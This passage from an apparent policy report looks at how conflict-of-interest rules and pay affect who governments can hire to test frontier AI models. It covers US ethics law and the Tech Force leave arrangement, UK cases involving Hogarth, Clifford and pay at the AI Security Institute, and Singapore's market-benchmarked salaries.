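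The law treats the interests of an official's spouse, minor children and outside employer as the official's own. The same applies to any company with which the official is negotiating a job, so a tester discussing a post at OpenAI has to stop working on OpenAI's models.

Section 209 bars anyone except the government from paying federal employees for their government work. Both the payer and the employee risk a fine and imprisonment. The ban does not cover special government employees, temporary officials who may serve no more than 130 days in a year, but Section 208 still applies to them, and 130 days is too few to run a testing programme. David Sacks advised the White House on AI and cryptocurrency as a special government employee, and congressional Democrats opened an ethics inquiry into him in September 2025 (Nextgov/FCW's *Democrats launch ethics investigation into AI and crypto czar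 David Sacks* (2025)).

A separate impartiality rule applies when a reasonable person would doubt an official's fairness. It normally keeps new officials out of matters involving a former employer for a year, even if they own no shares, unless their agency authorises them to take part.

Officials who have a conflict can recuse themselves from the matter. This costs them no money, but the agency loses their work on it. They can also sell the shares. Officials required to sell can postpone capital gains tax under section 1043 of the Internal Revenue Code if they obtain a certificate of divestiture from the Office of Government Ethics before the sale. They then have 60 days to put the proceeds into US government securities or an approved diversified fund, and they owe the postponed tax when they sell that investment.

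An agency can also waive section 208 in writing if the official's interest is too small to be likely to affect the integrity of their work. General exemptions cover small holdings in publicly traded companies, but not shares in private companies.

### A researcher asked to test her old company's model

Suppose a researcher at a private AI company joins CAISI at a salary of $187,093, the most its ZP-IV pay band allows in Washington. She has vested shares worth $2 million, up from $400,000 when they vested and she paid income tax on them. Another $1.5 million of shares would vest over the next three years. CAISI asks her to test that company's newest model.

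She cannot do this while she holds the shares, because a finding that the model helps hackers could delay its release and reduce the company's value. A waiver is unlikely, since her vested shares alone are worth more than ten times her salary.

| Her choice | Unvested shares | Can she test the company's models? |
|---|---|---|
| Take unpaid leave and keep all shares | May continue to vest | No |
| Resign and keep the vested shares | Loses $1.5 million | Not without a waiver |
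| Resign and sell the vested shares | Loses $1.5 million | Yes, after a year or with CAISI's permission |

The unvested shares she would lose by resigning equal about eight years of her federal salary. If she sold the vested shares, she would owe about $381,000 on a gain of $1.6 million, at the top federal rate of 23.8%. With a certificate, she could put the whole $2 million into a diversified fund and owe nothing that year. If she later sold the fund for $2.3 million, she would owe tax on a gain of $1.9 million.

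But she may not be able to sell, because her company is private and may exclude former staff from any share sale it approves. She could sell before joining CAISI, but only serving officials can get the certificate, so she would have to pay the tax straight away.

The company could help by letting her shares vest early. The Justice Department approved such an agreement for a federal employee in 2002, according to *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The company in that case had made similar agreements for other former staff, such as those dividing property in a divorce. But the department has refused to approve discretionary share options or separation payments from former employers. A large payment outside the company's normal practice can also bar the recipient from working on matters involving the company for two years.

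Her shares could also prevent her from working on rival companies' models, since a bad result for a rival might benefit her own company. Ethics officials would have to decide whether that effect was direct and predictable enough to disqualify her.

### The Tech Force leave arrangement

The Tech Force recruits mostly early-career staff, but OPM also wanted experienced engineering managers from partner companies to lead them. Defense One's *After shedding thousands of feds, Trump admin's new 'Tech Force'* (2025) reported that these managers would take unpaid leave from their companies and become full-time federal employees without having to sell their shares. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the programme said on its website that it expected participants to keep deferred pay such as unvested shares, although companies would review the details case by case.

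It was unclear whether section 209 allowed shares to vest during government service. Kupor (2026) argued in *Pounding the Rock at OPM* that making recruits forfeit deferred pay would be "unworkable", because nearly everyone the programme wanted to recruit from companies had a substantial amount of it.

OPM asked the Justice Department about a hypothetical case. In December 2024, a large, publicly traded company awards an employee shares that vest quarterly over three years. In January 2026, the employee starts 12 months of unpaid leave to work for a federal agency. A third of the shares would vest during that leave. If the full award were worth $600,000, the employee would receive $200,000 in shares that year, slightly more than the highest General Schedule salary.

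The Office of Legal Counsel concluded in March 2026 that this would generally be legal. Section 209 forbids only payments with an "intentional, direct link" to government service, and the employee had earned these shares before the government job was in view. The conclusion depends on several conditions:

- The company makes any discretionary share awards before it decides whom to nominate.
- Staff on government leave get the same benefits, including health insurance, as colleagues on comparable leave.
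- The employee stays out of any matter that affects the company.

New share awards during the leave could still break the law.

Kupor wrote that the opinion binds the executive branch and lets companies and recruits proceed confidently. That confidence is less justified for AI researchers, because the opinion assumes the company is publicly traded and leaves open how the law treats shares in start-ups. The opinion also relies on OPM's description of typical recruits as young and relatively inexperienced, with standard pay packages. Yet an OPM spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW, in *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026), that the opinion would probably apply mainly to the 100 or more managers the programme was seeking. Managers are more likely to have individually negotiated awards, and an award is less certain to be legal the more discretion the company has over it.

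The opinion did not resolve the section 208 problem either. OPM asked the department to assume that recusal would solve it. Little experience supported that assumption, since the first manager from a company had not started as of late May 2026, according to FedScoop.

### Objections and OPM's reply

Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, told Nextgov/FCW that the Bush administration would not have let someone with AI shares advise the government on AI. He doubted that recusal would be easy without knowing what the recruits would do. Cynthia Brown of CREW questioned whether the recruits would serve the public or steer government decisions to benefit their employers.

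Democratic senators had already raised similar concerns about other Trump administration officials. The Guardian's *Doge employees hold stock in firms set to benefit from cuts* (2025) reported that Elizabeth Warren, Ron Wyden and Jack Reed asked in May 2025 for an investigation into Department of Government Efficiency staff who owned shares in companies that could benefit from their work. According to ProPublica, one aide helped oversee mass layoffs at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau while holding up to $715,000 in stocks that the bureau's employees are barred from owning.

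Warren also objected when Michael Obadal, a nominee for a senior Army post, planned to keep his shares in the defence company Anduril, which is now a Tech Force partner. She wrote to him that the public could reasonably question whose interests he was protecting if he took part in a decision about an Anduril contract.

These senators objected to people with power over a regulator or a military budget. A Tech Force manager who rebuilds a benefits website has much less opportunity to help an employer, but one who chooses an agency's AI tools could affect the employer's sales.

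At the launch, Kupor said OPM had "run down" the conflict issues. He was more cautious by April 2026, when he told Fortune that he would not dismiss the risks but thought a "modicum of risk" was worth taking to bring in people with different experience (Rogelberg (2026), in *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce*). He said OPM would not put former company staff in a position to make procurement decisions. That would help protect government contracts but not the independence of model testing, because a manager with no say over contracts could still influence which models an agency tests or how it describes the results.

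In August 2026, CREW asked OPM's inspector general to investigate Kupor for promoting the trading company Robinhood as a Tech Force partner while he owned shares in it. In June he had reported selling Robinhood shares worth between $1.7 million and $3.5 million. Before his confirmation he had agreed to sell dozens of other investments, according to the news site NOTUS. OPM said its ethics review had not required him to sell the Robinhood shares because OPM had no financial relationship with the company.

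To prove a breach of section 208, investigators would have to show that the partnership affected Kupor's financial interest, which is difficult when a hiring programme is a tiny part of a large company's business. The impartiality rule is a bigger problem for him, because it concerns how his role would look to a reasonable person.

### Ian Hogarth and Matt Clifford

Britain relies mainly on officials declaring their interests and managing any conflicts, and has no general criminal ban like section 208. Board members of public bodies must declare private interests that conflict, or could be seen to conflict, with their public duties.

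Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who chairs AISI, was an early backer of Anthropic. To avoid a conflict of interest, he sold his stake after joining the government, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. He called the decision "expensive" and said it was not trivial for someone with a mortgage.

Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and, according to the article, could soon be worth $900 billion. A $100,000 stake would have grown to as much as $22.5 million, though new share issues would have reduced that figure. Tax relief like the American certificate could not make up for missing such growth, because it only postpones tax on past gains.

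The sale made AISI's work easier to trust. In April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and security experts widely cited its findings. Critics could have dismissed those findings more easily if AISI's chair had owned a stake in Anthropic.

Matt Clifford's conflict of interest came from a job, so selling shares could not remove it. He had chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds cutting-edge research with public money, since 2022. He had also advised the prime minister on AI and joined AISI's advisory board in 2023, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*. In early September 2026 he became Anthropic's managing director of international affairs, responsible for its relations with governments outside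 North America. He planned to remain ARIA's chair.

An ARIA spokesperson said the business department had formally reviewed the arrangement and agreed safeguards, including recusal (account cited in The Next Web, *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*). Anthropic said ARIA's executives, not its chair, made procurement and programme spending decisions (Figueiredo, 2026, *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*).

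Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the dual role "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister on 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked how the government had assessed the conflict, how it would protect commercially valuable information and whether some conflicts were too serious for recusal to resolve.

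Clifford resigned from ARIA three days later, saying he did not want his new job to distract from its work (Times Higher Education, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, 2026). In a letter the same day, Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, asked the government to publish its assessment and say whether it would review the rules on moves between senior public posts and technology companies. He also asked whether ministers had considered how the arrangement would look to the public (House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA*, 2026).

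Recusal works better for someone with a narrow job than for the chair of a whole agency. Clifford could have left the room whenever ARIA discussed Anthropic, but much of ARIA's research involves AI, and its plans for other projects could also have been useful to an AI company.

### How strict the rules should be

Strict rules make it harder to hire people who have recently built advanced models. President Kennedy warned in 1961 that ethics laws could create unnecessary obstacles to recruiting qualified people, and the Office of Legal Counsel quoted that warning to support its reading of section 209. The Institute for Law & AI expects uncertainty about the rules to deter senior engineering managers most, because they have the most deferred pay to lose. A government that hired only people without company shares would exclude many experts who know how developers train and test their models.

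Loose rules can make test results less useful even if every tester is honest. If a tester owns shares in a company and finds its model safe, outsiders cannot tell whether the shares influenced the result. The agency may then need someone else to repeat the work.

How much recusal limits a testing team depends on how many companies' models it covers. Suppose a team has 20 testers who each own shares in one of five leading developers, with four testers per developer. If they must recuse themselves only from models made by the company whose shares they own, 16 people can test each model. If they must also avoid rivals' models, nobody can test any of the five developers' models. Even under the narrower rule, the four people who know a company's methods best cannot work on its models.

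The Tech Force arrangement is therefore reasonable for staff who modernise old government systems, provided they take no part in decisions that affect their companies. People who test models or decide what to publish about them should not be on leave from a developer or own shares in one. A government could lose fewer candidates to this rule by checking their holdings before making an offer and timing start dates around company share sales. It would still lose some, especially those with large unvested awards, but the people it hired could test any developer's models once the cooling-off period ended.

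## Technical pay in the British civil service and at the AI Security Institute

British departments can add an allowance to the salary of someone with scarce technical skills. Under the civil service's digital and data pay framework, the largest allowance at the Home Office is £18,721 a year. The AI Security Institute (AISI) works outside that framework and pays allowances of up to £70,395. It can also appoint technical staff without the open competition that civil service law normally requires.

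### The digital and data pay framework

The framework dates from about 2020. Allowances went up to £10,000 in May 2024, when Civil Service World reported that the government was recalculating the rates to keep up with the market. According to the Government Digital Service, an updated version became available to all departments in March 2025. Departments that adopt it can pay extra to people with the right skills in hard-to-fill digital, data and cybersecurity jobs.

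The Home Office's *Pay Framework Allowance (PFA)* page gives its rates for 2026–27.

| Grade | Lowest base salary outside London | Largest allowance | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Executive Officer | £49,850 | £7,550 | £57,400 |
| Grade 7 | £62,732 | £17,668 | £80,400 |
| Grade 6 | £76,879 | £18,721 | £95,600 |

Recruits from outside the civil service start at the bottom of the base range. Base salaries in London start £4,000 higher, but the Home Office lists only one maximum total for each grade. A London recruit with top marks therefore appears to get the same total as one elsewhere, but with a smaller allowance.

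After passing the interview, a candidate accepts a provisional offer. The Home Office then sends a link to an online assessment, and the candidate has ten working days to rate their own ability in six skills and supply evidence. The Home Office takes up to ten more working days to decide on the allowance. A Grade 7 recruit may therefore wait up to four weeks after accepting the offer to learn whether the job pays £62,732 or £80,400.

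Self-ratings are a weak basis for pay, as they were for ranking applicants in the United States. However, the Home Office also asks for evidence and has already interviewed the candidate. The allowance does not count towards the pension. The Home Office reviews it every year and can cut or withdraw it at any time.

The Cabinet Office's *Civil Service Pay Remit Guidance 2026 to 2027* (2026) limits the rise in a department's pay costs to 3.5%. New allowances normally count towards that limit, but allowances under the framework do not. To offer them, the department needs an approved business case and usually has to fund them by spending less on temporary contractors.

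Full allowances for 20 Grade 6 specialists outside London would cost £374,420 a year. A department with many contractors might save that much by replacing some of them with permanent staff, but a new AI testing team has no contractors to replace. The new team would have to show that the allowances would avoid future costs, which is harder.

Departments can also request a larger pay rise for a specialist group of fewer than 500 people without going to a minister, but only if the rise exceeds the 3.5% limit by less than one percentage point. Even a 4.5% rise would add only about £3,500 to a salary at the bottom of the Home Office's Grade 6 range.

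The Government Digital Service describes the framework as self-funded, but does not say how many departments have adopted it or how much they have saved on contractors. It wants one in ten civil servants to work in a digital or technology job, and expects to fill some of those jobs through retraining. In July 2025, 24 government data scientists finished a 12-week course in machine-learning engineering, and the total was due to reach 50 by December. The course could help departments build their own AI tools, but 12 weeks is probably too short to teach someone to design tests for a frontier model.

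### Approval for the highest salaries

Senior civil servants have their own pay bands. The UK government's *Practitioner Guidance on the 2026-27 Senior Civil Service Pay Framework* (2026) sets them at £86,000 to £117,800 for deputy directors, £105,000 to £162,500 for directors and £135,000 to £208,100 for directors general. An expert in one of these posts can earn more than the digital framework allows, but the posts are mostly for people who lead large teams or policy areas.

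A department normally needs the consent of the chief secretary to the Treasury, a minister, before it advertises a job paying more than £174,000. If the salary is within the standard senior bands, the civil service's chief operating officer can approve it instead. Bonuses worth more than £25,000 a year also need the chief secretary's consent. HM Treasury's *Guidance for the approval of senior pay* (2025) requires departments to show that they have considered consistency between grades and the effect on the rest of the public sector.

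The Treasury has relaxed these controls slightly. The threshold for ministerial approval of new salaries was £150,000 until the Treasury raised it in July 2025 (Markson, 2025, *Treasury hikes threshold for when new salaries require senior minister's approval*). A later update let departments increase packages for new appointees by up to 5% without the minister's consent (Civil Service World, *Departments get greater freedom to raise senior salaries without ministerial approval*).

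Departments can also pay a Pivotal Role Allowance to keep a senior specialist who is likely to leave. They must have evidence of that risk, such as an approach from a headhunter, and show that the job is critical and needs skills that are scarce in the civil service. They pay it in instalments as the person reaches agreed milestones, and review it every six months. These conditions would have prevented many of the faults in retention payments at CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, which gave them to whole categories of staff and kept poor records.

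The allowance has no individual maximum, but a department must consult the Cabinet Office before spending more than 0.5% of its senior pay bill on all such allowances. If that bill were £20 million, the threshold would be £100,000. Departments cannot use the allowance to attract recruits or pay it to staff below the Senior Civil Service, and most people who test AI models would be below that level.

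### AISI's salary levels

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has five salary levels for technical staff. The table uses figures from AISI's job notice *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, which closed in September 2026, and adds the employer's pension contribution at 28.97% of base salary.

| Level | Salary | Base | Technical talent allowance | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
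| 3 | £65,000 to £75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150 to £35,150 | £11,500 |
| 4 | £85,000 to £95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645 to £47,645 | £13,700 |
| 5 | £105,000 to £115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380 to £53,380 | £17,900 |
| 6 | £125,000 to £135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395 to £60,395 | £21,600 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £21,600 |

The level depends on the scope of the job and the recruit's experience. The AI Security Institute (AISI) keeps the job outside the digital framework because it needs in-depth expertise in frontier AI safety and advanced AI architectures. According to AISI's *Careers* page, the allowance is an ordinary part of the salary, and staff can spend it as they like.

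The Home Office pays a Grade 6 specialist at most £95,600, about the same as the top of AISI's Level 4. AISI's Level 7 allowance is nearly four times the Home Office's largest allowance. The Star reports that only senior leaders at AISI can earn more than £145,000, which it converts to about $195,000. AISI's top technical salary is therefore almost equal to the $197,200 ceiling on CAISI's pay bands.

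Salaries at OpenAI's London office averaged about £790,000 in 2025, so someone at AISI's Level 7 earns 82% less in salary alone. The gap is about 93% with AISI's pension contribution and OpenAI's shares included. It is probably wider for a leading researcher, since OpenAI's average includes sales and government affairs staff.

### What the allowance does to pensions

AISI pays pension contributions on base salary but not on the allowance. At Level 7 the contribution is about £21,600, or 15% of base salary and allowance combined. It would be about £42,000 if the allowance counted too.

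This makes AISI's offer less generous, compared with other civil service jobs, than its salaries suggest. A Level 7 researcher's salary is £27,200 higher than that of a deputy director at the top of the standard range, but the difference in total package is about £14,700 if the same pension rate applies to the deputy director's whole salary. On the same assumption, a Level 6 researcher on £125,000 has a higher salary than the deputy director but a smaller package, at about £146,600 compared with £151,900.

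The smaller pension matters little to a researcher who plans to return to industry after two years, but more to someone AISI would like to keep for ten. The arrangement costs the government less than paying the whole salary as base, and it keeps base salaries close to those of other civil servants. The base at Levels 6 and 7 is slightly below the Home Office's minimum for Grade 6.

### No rise in advertised salaries since 2024

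In August 2024, the AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then known, advertised a senior research job at Levels 5 and 6 for £105,000 to £135,000. The range for those two levels was the same in 2026, but the split between base salary and allowance had changed.

| Bottom of Level 5 | 2024 notice | 2026 notice |
|---|---|---|
| Base salary | £54,710 | £61,620 |
| Allowance | £50,290 | £43,380 |
| Total salary | £105,000 | £105,000 |
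| Employer's pension contribution | £14,771 | £17,851 |

Including the pension contribution, the package rose by 2.6% in two years. The pattern is the same at Level 7, where an earlier AI Security Institute notice, *Cyber Security researcher*, listed a base of £68,770 and an allowance of £76,230. The base has since risen by £5,835 and the allowance has fallen by the same amount. At the current pension rate, this raises the employer's contribution from about £19,900 to £21,600 but leaves the salary unchanged.

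AISI has in effect offset increases in base salary by cutting the allowance, so after inflation, an offer at the same level is worth less in 2026 than it was in 2024. OpenAI's average London package roughly doubled in 2025. The AISI figures are for new recruits, and AISI may have treated existing staff differently.

### Hiring under a class approval

Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 lets the Civil Service Commission make exceptions to open competition when the needs of the civil service justify them. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains how AISI came to use this power.

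AISI approached the Commission in 2024 because it wanted to recruit people who, according to the Commission, were used to starting work about a week after applying. AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), argued that AISI had to start work quickly and could not find the skills it needed elsewhere in government.

The Commission responded by piloting "class approvals", which cover groups of appointments that meet set conditions, so AISI does not have to make a separate case for each person. The conditions cover the type of job and how AISI selects people, which must include technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission monitors whether AISI meets them. It first allowed a small number of appointments, then increased DSIT's allowance as AISI improved its processes and reporting. It has since extended class approvals to other organisations.

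The exception does not mean that AISI skips assessment. For the biological models job, a hire runs as follows:

1. The applicant sends a CV and answers a few short questions. AISI reviews applications as they arrive.
2. AISI holds a short screening interview about skills and motivation.
3. The applicant completes a technical test at home.
4. An AISI specialist discusses the test with the applicant.
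5. A behavioural interview covers communication, judgement and teamwork.
6. The applicant has a 30-minute conversation with senior leaders.

AISI's six-stage process tests skill more rigorously than the résumé checks and self-ratings that most American competitive hiring has relied on. It also lets AISI look for the best candidate, whereas OPM tells agencies using direct hire to take qualified people roughly in the order they apply. But six stages are unlikely to fit into a week, and the Commission gives no figure for how long AISI takes to hire.

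Outsiders can see only some of the exceptions, because the Civil Service Commission's monthly list covers only those at director level and above. It gives each person's name, job and length of approval. *January 2026 Exceptions at and above Pay Band 2* (Civil Service Commission, 2026), for example, lists a 24-month appointment as director of data at the water regulator Ofwat. The total salary at AISI's Level 7 is within the range for directors, but the base salary is below the minimum for deputy directors. If the Commission goes by grade or base salary, most of AISI's technical appointments would not appear on the list. Publishing the number of people AISI appoints under class approvals each year would fill that gap without naming junior staff.

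### Secondments, nationality and security clearance

The 2024 research job was for 12 to 24 months. AISI offered it as a temporary appointment, a loan for existing civil servants or a secondment, in which the person remains employed by another organisation. The Commission counts secondments as exceptions even when the person has won an open competition.

Secondments also offered a way round the civil service's nationality rules. In 2024 AISI told applicants who did not meet those rules that it might be able to second them from their current employer or another organisation. The American law on borrowing staff excludes ordinary companies, but AISI's offer did not. A secondee from an AI developer would have a conflict of interest if AISI asked them to test their employer's models.

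AISI now needs this workaround less often because it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. Applicants for other jobs must still meet the civil service nationality rules, for instance through Commonwealth citizenship or indefinite leave to remain in the UK. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American, chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco, according to the New York Times article reprinted in The Star. He leads a red team, which attacks AI models to find weaknesses in their safeguards.

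Security clearance requirements narrow this field. The biological models job requires Developed Vetting, a high level of clearance that usually requires about ten years of residence in the UK. Lower levels usually require two to five years, and some AISI jobs need no vetting. Recruiting from abroad is therefore hardest for AISI's most sensitive work, such as testing whether models help people make biological weapons.

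In the cybersecurity notice, AISI asked people to stay at least 24 months, up from 12 in the 2024 research notice. Even if each of 100 technical staff stayed two years, it would have to replace about one person a week.

### Who has joined and who has left

AISI had grown to more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 advanced models by the time of DSIT's annual report for 2025–26. CAISI's budget is much smaller than AISI's, at about $10 million in 2026, according to The Star.

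Several of the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) leaders came from the companies it tests. In June 2026 its *About* page listed Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's governance team, as chief technology officer. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The Star reported that many AISI staff had turned down multimillion-dollar packages for what some called a "tour of duty" in government.

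Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, also conclude that AISI has attracted top technical talent despite paying less than companies. They cite the Commission's article about its own scheme for this, so they add little independent evidence. The careers of AISI's senior staff show more convincingly that it could recruit such people, but not whether the allowance, the faster hiring or the work itself persuaded them.

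Much of that leadership changed in the second half of 2026. Leung gave up her full-time post at the end of September for personal reasons but remained involved as vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In October the institute was inviting expressions of interest in the research director's job, and by November its careers page described Irving as the former chief scientist. Two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, had also replaced the interim director, Adam Beaumont, and they signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

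These changes show how quickly a young organisation can lose the people who built it, but they are weak evidence about pay. Leung left her post for other reasons, Beaumont's appointment was always temporary, and AISI's salary levels do not apply to its senior leaders.

In mid-2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) advertised for a Pay and Reward Lead to work on technical allowances, retention and "non-standard reward approaches". AISI called this work a top priority for its director and chief technology officer, and said it was trying to solve "complex and novel problems" with pay and retention. This suggests that AISI was dissatisfied with its pay system. The notice gives no resignation figures, though, so AISI may have been trying to prevent departures as much as respond to them.

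AISI could probably afford to raise salaries if the government allowed it. It has £66 million a year, which also has to cover other staff, research and grants. Paying 100 people at Level 7 would cost £16.7 million including pension contributions, about a quarter of that budget. Raising each of those salaries to £174,000, the point above which the Treasury minister normally has to consent, would cost another £2.9 million. The pay lead's duties include working on pay proposals with DSIT and the rest of government, which suggests that AISI can't set pay on its own.

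To find out whether low pay drives people away, AISI would need to record how many technical staff resign each year, where they go and what they earn there. It would also need to separate resignations from appointments that end on schedule, because a researcher returning to a university after an agreed two years is not a retention failure.

### Whether the allowance is fair

The pay lead AISI wanted to hire to design its pay policy would earn £44,620, plus £12,926 in employer's pension contributions. A Level 7 researcher earns more than three times that salary. Level 4 staff have a base salary similar to the pay lead's, at £47,355, but earn £85,000 to £95,000, about twice as much as the pay lead. The allowance accounts for almost all of the difference.

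Civil servants without such an allowance have reason to resent this. From April 2026 the government gave most senior civil servants performance-related raises of £750 to £4,000 on top of the general increase, but it has not introduced similar progression for lower grades. The FDA, a civil service union, called extending progression to those grades its "top pay priority" in *Pay progression for Senior Civil Servants is welcome*. A policy adviser at AISI could make the same complaint while working alongside a colleague on double the salary, though the union was not writing about AISI.

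Large allowances can also draw people away from other departments. A Grade 6 data scientist on the Home Office's maximum pay could gain £49,400 a year by moving to Level 7 at AISI. The government as a whole would then pay more without gaining an expert. The Cabinet Office discourages departments from bidding against each other for the same skills.

AISI's best defence is that the allowance reflects what people could earn elsewhere. A machine-learning researcher who could join OpenAI would give up far more pay to work for the government than most personnel specialists do. The total cost is also modest, since an average allowance of £50,000 for 100 people would come to £5 million a year. Withdrawing it would save little if AISI then had to rely on companies to test their own models.

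That defence is weaker where AI companies also want non-technical staff. OpenAI's London office employs people in government affairs, and Anthropic hired Matt Clifford, a former AISI adviser, to manage its government relations. A policy specialist who understands both AI and Whitehall may have an outside offer as good as an engineer's. AISI could answer the fairness objection better by basing allowances on evidence of scarce skills and outside pay, whatever the job title. Some policy staff would then qualify, and technical staff with easily replaced skills might get less.

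## Singapore's market-benchmarked public salaries

Singapore tries to keep ordinary public pay close to private earnings, so that fewer posts need exceptions like AISI's allowances or most of the American tools. A formula links ministers' pay to the incomes of the country's highest earners, and periodic reviews compare civil servants' salaries with the market. The formula gets more attention, but it does not set the pay of engineers or AI specialists.

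### The formula for ministers

The formula gives a reference salary for MR4, the entry grade for ministers, at which 10 of the 16 ministers serve. The government finds the median income of the 1,000 Singaporeans who earn the most, then takes off 40% to reflect the ethos of public service:

reference salary = median annual income of the top 1,000 citizen earners × (1 − 0.40)

*Ministerial Statement by Coordinating Minister for Public Services, Mr Chan Chun Sing* (2026) puts the median at slightly above S$3 million, which gives a reference salary of S$1.8 million. (A Singapore dollar is worth roughly three quarters of a US dollar.) Using the median rather than the average keeps a few very high incomes from raising ministers' pay.

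| | Old reference | New reference |
|---|---|---|
| Median income of the top 1,000, implied by the formula | S$1.83 million | S$3 million |
| MR4 minister | S$1.1 million | S$1.8 million |
| Fixed part of MR4 pay (about 65%) | S$715,000 | S$1.17 million |
| Variable part (about 35%) | S$385,000 | S$630,000 |
| Prime minister (twice MR4) | S$2.2 million | S$3.6 million |

The reference salary includes bonuses at an assumed level. One of these, the National Bonus, is worth up to six months' pay and depends on unemployment, economic growth, and the real income growth of citizens at the median and at the 20th percentile. From January 2027 the government will tighten the targets for unemployment and incomes, but lower the growth target from 3–5% a year to 2–4%, because growth has averaged about 2.6% over the past decade.

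The prime minister decides each minister's individual performance bonus, which can also range from nothing to six months' pay. In 2025 these bonuses ranged from three to six months' pay (Wong, 2026, *PM Lawrence Wong on Government's Response to 2026 Review of Salaries*). Ministers get no pension and no perks outside the published package, which Singapore calls a "clean wage".

### The 2026 review

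The formula dates from 2012, when ministers took a 36% pay cut to calm public anger about their salaries, according to The Star's *Ministers to get more pay* (2026). The reference salary then stayed at S$1.1 million. The government turned down a committee's 2017 recommendation to raise it and put off the review due in 2023.

A new committee started work in December 2025, and the government published its report on 8 September 2026. The government accepted the S$1.8 million reference, a 64% increase, but is phasing it in. Serving ministers could get a one-off raise of up to 9% from 15 October, which would take an MR4 minister to about S$1.2 million. The new MR4 range starts at S$1.35 million, and Lawrence Wong, the prime minister, expects most of them to reach it by the end of the parliamentary term. Wong's own salary follows the formula immediately, and he has promised to donate the whole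 increase for five years.

A government can have a pay formula and still not apply it. Singapore left its ministerial benchmark unapplied for years, as the United States did with its locality pay formula, even though Singapore's official commitment to market pay was much stronger.

Senior civil servants and judges come under separate frameworks. About 300 members of the Administrative Service, the elite corps of administrators, and 30 judges and other statutory office holders got raises of 5% to 12% in October 2022, according to the Public Service Division's *Salary adjustments for the Administrative Service, Judicial and Statutory Appointment Holders* (2022). These were their first raises in almost 15 years. The reference salaries of the most senior permanent secretaries, who run ministries, now exceed S$1.8 million.

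### How the civil service follows the market

The Public Service Division, the central personnel agency, grades jobs much as OPM does. The Division's *Design and Application of Grading Systems in the Singapore Public Service* (2021) describes a scoring method that measures the knowledge a job needs, the difficulty of its problems and its responsibility. Unlike OPM, the Division then groups similar jobs into "schemes of service", each with its own pay structure, so it can raise pay for one kind of work without raising it for all.

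For jobs that also exist in companies, the Division looks at what companies pay for similar work. For jobs with no private equivalent, it looks at what companies would pay people with similar qualifications and skills. These are roughly the two approaches that the Federal Salary Council and the Congressional Budget Office use in the United States.

Singapore aims for civil service pay to "keep pace with, but not lead" the market. In August 2022, about 23,000 officers got raises of 5% to 14%, the first such revision since 2014, according to the Public Service Division's *Civil Service adjusts salaries to keep pace with the market* (2022). The largest raises went to operations support staff, as part of an effort to lift low wages. The latest review gave about 22,000 officers raises of 2% to 9% from August 2026, according to the division's *Eligible civil servants to receive salary adjustments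 of 2% to 9%* (2026). On the main management scheme, grades further behind the market got larger raises and officers whose pay was already competitive got none, distinctions that American locality pay does not make.

Reviews every four to eight years are slow for a market like AI. Software engineers' pay in Singapore rose by 22% in 2021 alone, according to a report by the job site NodeFlair and the investor Quest Ventures, cited in The Straits Times' *Increased salary thresholds for foreigners might deepen hiring woes* (2022). Agencies have some room to respond between reviews because, according to Careers@Gov's *Career Progression and Benefits*, starting salaries also depend on the recruit's experience and labour market conditions.

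### What government engineers earn

Most government engineers who build shared digital services work for the Government Technology Agency (GovTech). According to Chan's *Question on including pay ranges, FWAs and flexible compensation options*, agencies choose whether to include salaries in their job advertisements, so the public figures are incomplete. NodeFlair's *Senior Software Engineer (Singpass)*, a 2024 listing for work on the national digital identity system, gave a monthly salary. NodeFlair published its own salary estimates for two 2026 jobs, *Software Engineer, BCA* and *Principal Software Engineer*. Ravio, which sells pay data, covers engineers at technology companies in Singapore.

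| Job | Salary for 12 months |
|---|---|
| GovTech software engineer (estimate) | S$110,500 to S$190,300 |
| GovTech senior software engineer (2024 listing) | S$138,000 to S$186,000 |
| GovTech principal software engineer (estimate) | S$203,100 to S$308,600 |
| Mid-level engineer at a technology company | S$131,600 to S$191,400, median S$162,000 |

The GovTech ranges for engineers below principal level overlap almost completely with the company range. The comparison is rough, because two of the rows are a job site's estimates and bonuses or shares could change the result. Still, GovTech appears to compete with ordinary technology employers on salary, which few American agencies can do for senior staff.

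The lowest base salary for researchers in OpenAI's American visa filings is US$245,000, or about S$327,000 at the exchange rate above. Even before counting shares, that is more than the estimated maximum for a GovTech principal engineer. Asia News Network's *AI salaries in Singapore rising 5 times faster than overall wages* reports that Chinese companies offer Singapore's PhD graduates S$200,000 a year or more to move to China, and that OpenAI plans to create more than 200 technical jobs in Singapore. A government that follows market salaries rather than leading them will usually lose candidates who have one of the best offers.

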